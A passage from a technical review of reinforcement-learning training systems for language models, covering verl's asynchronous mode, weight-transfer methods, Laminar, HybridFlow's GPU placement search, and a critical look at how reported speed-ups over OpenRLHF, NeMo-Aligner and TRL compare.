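| Separate GPUs, streaming with stale and interrupted samples | 17 h 22 min | 30.9% |

AIME is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so the accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods. The results suggest that the 2.35-fold speed-up came with little or no loss of quality here. The developers still advise keeping the staleness setting below 1, because too many old samples can make the model worse.

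### The checkpoint engine

Running training and generation on separate GPUs brings back the weight transfer between machines that HybridFlow's design avoided. verl now handles this transfer with a checkpoint engine, a common interface that streams weights from any of its training libraries to any of its generation engines. The default method broadcasts the full weights, so transfer time grows with model size.

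verl's *Delta Weight Sync* (July 2026) describes a cheaper method, which sends only the numbers that have changed. Only 1 to 3% of the bytes change in a typical step, presumably because most updates are too small to alter a number stored in 16 bits. Each training GPU compares its shard with a snapshot from the previous transfer, and the engine sends the new values with their positions. The generation engine overwrites those positions and ends up with exactly the same weights as after a full broadcast.

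| Model | Full broadcast | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 s | 3.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.9 s | 12.0 s |

Transferring the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model between machines takes 12 seconds, about as long as HybridFlow's transition on shared GPUs took for a 70-billion-parameter model. The transfer test is newer and ran on faster H100 GPUs, so the times are not directly comparable, but the result weakens one of the original reasons for sharing GPUs. This transfer method currently works only with FSDP training and the SGLang generation engine.

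Generation engines are also taking over some of the resharding. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation lists one method for cases where training and generation divide the model differently, and another in which each generation GPU fetches only its own slice of the weights. Using the second method, vLLM (2026) moved the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, from 32 training machines to 16 generation machines in 7.53 seconds.

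### Laminar

HybridFlow's first author, Guangming Sheng, also led the work on *Laminar*, a system that does not share GPUs between training and generation. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that most asynchronous systems still have a bottleneck because all the generation copies must take new weights at the same time, so copies that finish early have to wait for the slowest. Allowing responses to come from weights several versions old reduces the waiting but can slow down learning. Interrupting responses to load new weights also avoids some of the waiting, but the engine must then rebuild the cache, and a single response mixes text from different versions of the actor.

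Laminar lets each generation copy update its weights when it is ready. Sending weights directly between GPUs would make this difficult, because either a GPU would have to set aside scarce memory for an extra set of weights or the actor would have to pause each time a copy updates. Laminar therefore stores the weights in CPU memory, in a "relay" process on each generation machine. The actor sends its weights to one master relay and resumes training. The master reshards them for generation and passes them along a chain of the other relays. When a generation copy finishes a batch, it loads the latest weights from the relay on its own machine.

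The actor paused for 0.64 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.40 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model. Passing the larger model from the master to 127 other relays took less than 1.6 seconds. The average wait for generation copies was up to 37% shorter than with a simultaneous transfer between GPUs.

A copy of the model can still end up generating only a few long responses. Generating a token for eight responses takes almost as long as for 64, so Laminar moves these long responses onto a few copies and lets the rest start again with new weights. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, this raised generation throughput by 26%.

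On mathematics problems, with clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs, Laminar's throughput averaged 2.56 times that of verl 0.5.0 on shared GPUs, and the advantage grew with cluster size. Laminar's developers built two of the asynchronous systems used for comparison on top of verl, because several existing systems were closed or ran only on other hardware. This makes the comparison more uniform, but the results depend on how well they tuned those versions.

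The learning-speed results are more informative than the throughput results. Laminar's reward rose 1.77 times as fast as that of its best rival, ordinary synchronous verl, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter model. The other asynchronous systems processed more tokens per second than verl but learned more slowly, which Sheng, Tong and colleagues attribute to stale data and mixed versions.

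## Placing the models on GPUs and judging the reported speed-ups

Anyone who runs HybridFlow must decide which models share GPUs, how many GPUs each group of models gets, and how to split each model across them. Because these choices can change the system's speed a lot, Sheng and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the fastest arrangement before training starts.

### How the placement search works

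There are 15 ways to group PPO's four models. They can all share the same GPUs (one way), all be separate (one way), or form a group of three and a single model (four ways), two pairs (three ways), or a pair and two single models (six ways). For each grouping, the program:

1. finds the smallest number of GPUs that gives each group enough memory;
2. goes through the ways of dividing the cluster among the groups, starting from those minimums;
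3. tries different numbers of tensor slices and pipeline stages for each model, estimates how long the model's work would take with each, and keeps the fastest;
4. combines the estimates into the time for a whole iteration.

The program then returns the arrangement with the shortest estimated iteration time. It makes these estimates using formulas that account for the different bottlenecks of training and generation, rather than trial runs. For the actor, it chooses a training layout first, then a generation layout. If the weights and key-value cache don't fit in GPU memory during generation, it splits the model into more parts.

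Step 4 adds up the times of models that share GPUs. Across groups, the slowest one determines how long a stage lasts:

iteration time = sum over stages of [ maximum over groups of ( sum of the times of the group's models ) ]

As an invented example, suppose that on the whole cluster, generation takes 20 seconds, each of the three preparation passes takes 2 seconds, and training takes 10 seconds each for the actor and the critic. The alternative is to put the actor and reference policy on half the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other half.

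| Seconds | All together | Two halves, each job takes 2 times as long | Two halves, each job takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Preparation | 6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Training | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 46 | 68 | 40.8 |

If halving the GPUs doubles the time for each job, sharing is much better because splitting leaves half of the cluster idle during generation. Splitting is faster here only if each job takes less than about 1.35 times as long on half of the GPUs. That happens when a model already has more GPUs than it can use efficiently.

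There are 333,375 ways to divide 128 GPUs among four separate models. The program saves time by storing the best layout for each model and number of GPUs, then reusing it across groupings. The search took at most half an hour on a CPU, which is short compared with days of training.

The formula leaves out the time needed to reshard weights and move data between models. Sheng and colleagues don't report how closely the estimated times matched measured ones. They say a generation simulator that accounted for varying cache sizes could improve the search.

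The search also runs only once. Gholipour and colleagues point out that response lengths change as the actor learns, so a fixed division of GPUs can become inefficient. *Nereus* (2026) describes a system that runs on top of verl, OpenRLHF or Laminar and adapts the parallel layout during training. The inefficiency probably varies from run to run. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues found that the average response length changed by only 1.6% in their main run.

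The search is also smaller in newer kinds of training. GRPO has no critic, which leaves three models and five ways to group them. If a program that checks mathematical answers also replaces the reward model, two models and two groupings remain.

### What the search chose

To test the search, Sheng and colleagues ran PPO in HybridFlow with the placements of the three rival systems and with the one that their program chose. The program's choice was the fastest in every case:

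| Models | GPUs | Fastest placement |
|---|---|---|
| All 13B or all 34B | 16 to 64 | All together |
| All 13B | 96 | Actor and reference policy on one half, critic and reward model on the other |
| All 13B | 128 | All separate: 64 GPUs for the actor, 32 for the critic, 16 each for the others |
| All 34B | 96 and 128 | Two halves, as above |
| 13B actor and reference policy, 70B critic and reward model | Up to 64 | All together |
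| Same mixture | 96 | Actor and reference policy apart from critic and reward model |
| Same mixture | 128 | Actor, reference policy and reward model on 64, critic on 64 |

The batch size explains most of this pattern. Each batch has 1,024 prompts, which is 64 per GPU on 16 GPUs but only eight per GPU on 128. With so few prompts per GPU, spreading every model over the whole cluster means more communication for each unit of computation. Placing the models on separate groups of GPUs lets each model run on fewer GPUs and lets the actor and critic train at the same time.

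In the mixed case, having all the models share all the GPUs beat the other placements by 44.8% on average on clusters of up to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, the best arrangement put the large reward model on the same GPUs as the actor and reference policy. The actor and reference policy are small and finish early, so their GPUs would otherwise have been idle during preparation.

This experiment is more informative about placement than the comparisons with other systems, because only the placement changed. It also suggests that users could do fairly well without the search. In every row but the last, the best grouping tested was one that a rival system already used. A user could have found it by trying the three groupings those systems used, but would still have had to choose how many GPUs to give each group. The experiment doesn't prove that the program found the best of all 15 groupings, since it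 measured only a few of them.

### The main benchmark

Sheng and colleagues measured the speed-ups of 1.53 to 20.57 times on up to 128 A100 GPUs. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using PPO, ReMax and Safe-RLHF, and all the models in a run were the same size. They compared HybridFlow with DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0, OpenRLHF 0.2.5 and NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0, which doesn't support ReMax. Each batch had 1,024 prompts, and every prompt and every response was 1,024 tokens long. Each result is an average over five iterations, measured after ten warm-up iterations.

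They measured throughput, which is the number of prompt and response tokens in a batch divided by the time for one iteration. Every system processed the same number of tokens, so a throughput 3 times as high simply means that an iteration took a third of the time. The PPO results were:

| HybridFlow's throughput relative to | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 times | 7.84 times |
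| OpenRLHF | 3.25 times | 5.93 times |
| NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 times | 20.57 times |

The gains were largest for 70-billion-parameter models, at 9.64 times on average.

The lowest speed-up in the range, 1.53 times, was over OpenRLHF on ReMax, with 7-billion-parameter models and 128 GPUs. With the same models and GPUs, HybridFlow's throughput was 1.68 times OpenRLHF's on PPO and 1.71 times on Safe-RLHF. OpenRLHF did relatively better on large clusters than on small ones. On eight GPUs, HybridFlow was at least 2.09 times as fast as any of the other systems.

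HybridFlow also gains less from each additional GPU as the cluster grows. Its strong-scaling efficiency, the increase in throughput divided by the increase in GPUs at a fixed batch size, averaged 66.8%. At that rate, going from 8 to 128 GPUs would raise throughput by a factor of about 10.7 instead of 16.

### Where the 20.57 comes from

The largest reported speed-up is for PPO against NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0. Sheng and colleagues attribute it to NeMo-Aligner's lack of a key-value cache during generation, which took up to 81.2% of its iteration time.

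But the missing cache can't explain the whole gap. If generation had taken no time, NeMo-Aligner would have been at most 5.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.188). In the most extreme case, HybridFlow would still have been almost 4 times as fast as this hypothetical NeMo-Aligner, even with HybridFlow's own generation time included. Something else must also have slowed NeMo-Aligner down, such as GPUs waiting for each other or a poor configuration, but the paper doesn't break this down.

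If NeMo-Aligner is excluded from the comparison, the largest PPO speed-up falls from 20.57× to 7.84×. The average speed-up of 3.25× over OpenRLHF is probably a better guide to what a user could have expected in 2024. Xibin Wu of ByteDance co-wrote both the HybridFlow and OpenRLHF papers, so the team presumably knew how to set OpenRLHF up.

Even so, the benchmark is hard to reconcile with OpenRLHF's own results. HybridFlow's average gains over OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat are similar, which suggests that those two systems ran at roughly the same speed. But in 2024, Hu and colleagues found OpenRLHF 1.82 to 2.5 times as fast as a tuned DeepSpeed-Chat on 16 or 32 A800 GPUs. One difference is that they moved the optimizer's statistics to CPU memory in both systems, which leaves room for larger batches on the GPUs. Sheng and colleagues turned this option off in all the systems for fairness, but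 that may have slowed OpenRLHF more than the others.

### What the benchmark leaves out

HybridFlow's benchmark used equal response lengths in case the older systems lacked continuous batching, which replaces each finished response in a batch with a new one. Real response lengths vary a lot. In a million chatbot conversations analysed in *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the median response was 378 tokens, while 5% of responses were longer than 1,373.

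Equal lengths could have affected the results in either direction. HybridFlow's generation engine, vLLM, supports continuous batching, so varied lengths might have increased its lead over systems without it. But they would also have left more GPUs idle. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that over 46% of GPU resources were idle in systems such as verl when training reasoning models.

Sheng and colleagues also did not compare learning curves or the quality of the trained models, and the benchmark's five iterations would be too few for that. All the systems ran the same algorithms, so in principle the actor should learn about the same amount per iteration. But generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and Gholipour and colleagues warn that this can distort learning. A faster system with a larger mismatch could need more iterations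 to learn as much.

The rival systems were also early-2024 versions, and such software changes quickly. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that OpenRLHF took 471 seconds to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 prompts. A November 2025 version of their paper gives 237 seconds for what appears to be the same test, which would mean that OpenRLHF's speed roughly doubled. Both versions give 855.09 seconds for DeepSpeed-Chat, so they probably reused the old measurement for that system.

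### verl against OpenRLHF

Two later papers time verl and OpenRLHF, and they disagree about which is faster.

Wang and colleagues developed RLHFSpec, which adds speculative decoding to verl, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the actor checks them in one pass. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on eight L40S GPUs, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Over the full RLHF process, RLHFSpec was up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF and up to 1.50 times as fast as verl. This suggests verl was about twice as fast as OpenRLHF, although the two maximums may come from different settings.

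Most of that difference seems to come from training. On the chatbot data, RLHFSpec generated text up to 2.52 times as fast as OpenRLHF and up to 2.16 times as fast as verl, so OpenRLHF and verl generated text at similar speeds. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenRLHF couldn't move idle model weights off the GPUs, so it ran short of memory and had to train in smaller batches. But OpenRLHF's 2024 paper lists an option to do this for the reference policy and reward model, so the explanation may apply only to the actor and critic, or to how Wang and colleagues configured the system.

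Hu and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared OpenRLHF 0.8.5 with verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with dynamic sampling, and set different limits on response length. With the largest model and the longest limit, for example, a training step took 329 seconds in OpenRLHF and 511 in verl. The table shows verl's time per step divided by OpenRLHF's, so a number above 1 means that OpenRLHF was faster:

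| Model | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.39 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the four ratios in each row. Hu and colleagues say they also used geometric means, but report 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68. The 1.68 can't be right, because it is higher than all four ratios for the 14-billion-parameter model. OpenRLHF was still faster in all 12 settings, but by less than they claim in the abstract.

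Memory may explain why the two papers disagree. At 16 bytes per parameter, training an actor and a critic with 8 billion parameters each takes 256 GB, and eight L40S GPUs have only 384 GB. Moving idle weights to the CPU helps a lot when memory is that tight. The H200 machine had about three times as much memory, and DAPO doesn't need a critic. Both papers also come from people with a system to promote. Both tests used a single machine, so they don't show how verl and OpenRLHF compare on the large clusters that HybridFlow was designed for.

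### verl against TRL and NeMo-Aligner

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had less of a stake in the outcome. They work at Meta and wanted to choose a library for training content classifiers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, they compared verl with TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, using GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text.

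| Tokens per second per GPU | verl | TRL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal moderation task | 4,600 | 1,854 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,500 | 730 | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues credit HybridFlow's design for the difference, but they did not test its parts separately. The placement search is an unlikely cause, because GRPO has no critic and they set the penalty for drifting from the reference policy to zero, which left few models to place.

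NeMo-Aligner also became much faster after the version in HybridFlow's benchmark. Shen and colleagues describe a generation stage that uses a key-value cache and runs on TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models quickly. With a 70-billion-parameter actor and critic and batches of 1,024, a step took 190 seconds on 192 H100 GPUs and 57 seconds on 768. Users could also give more prompts to GPUs that finished early. These timings show how NeMo-Aligner scales but include no comparison with verl.

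NVIDIA's engineers later moved closer to HybridFlow's approach. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes training on 576 H100 GPUs with a development branch of NeMo-Aligner. Training and generation shared the GPUs but used different layouts, with two copies of the model for training and 72 for generation. vLLM generated the text. We can therefore infer little from the 20.57 figure about how verl would compare with the last versions of NeMo-Aligner.

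### Why gains from different papers don't give a ranking

These results can't be combined to compare OpenRLHF with verl, because the models, hardware and software versions differ. Hu and colleagues found that OpenRLHF was 3.1 times as fast as TRL on GSM8K, while the Meta team found that verl was 2.0 times as fast as TRL on the same dataset. Dividing the first figure by the second would make OpenRLHF about 1.5 times as fast as verl, but the RLHFSpec results imply that it is half as fast.

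Gholipour and colleagues surveyed 80 methods for making this kind of training more efficient and found several reasons why their reported gains are not comparable:

- **Baselines differ.** A system called StreamRL was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as verl, but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a shared-GPU system that its own developers built.
- **Some papers time only generation.** DORA reports a gain of up to 8.2 times for generation and 2.12 times for the whole process.
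- **Units differ.** A system can process more samples per second but fewer tokens per second if its samples are shorter.
- **Some papers give the maximum and others the average.**
- **Gains depend on scale.** LlamaRL's gain of 10.7 times is for a model with 405 billion parameters, and there is no reason to expect the same with 7 billion.

They use HybridFlow's range of reported speed-ups as an example of the last problem and describe it as variation across configurations of one system. That is only partly right, since much of the range comes from switching the baseline from OpenRLHF to NeMo-Aligner.

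verl is now often the baseline itself, and the same caution applies. Chikhi and colleagues report iterations up to 62.5% shorter than verl's, or about 2.7 times as fast, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Their main contribution is a scheduler that groups prompts by expected response length, but within their own system it shortened iterations by only 10.9%. Most of the gain over verl therefore probably has other causes.

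To make results comparable, Gholipour and colleagues propose measuring the resources needed to reach a given level of model quality, for example in GPU-hours, and list what a paper should report. HybridFlow's benchmark covers much of that list. It reports the versions, the hardware, the response length and the unit of throughput, and gives both averages and maximums for PPO. But it has no evidence on learning, so readers can't use it to work out how many GPU-hours HybridFlow or its rivals need to reach a given quality.
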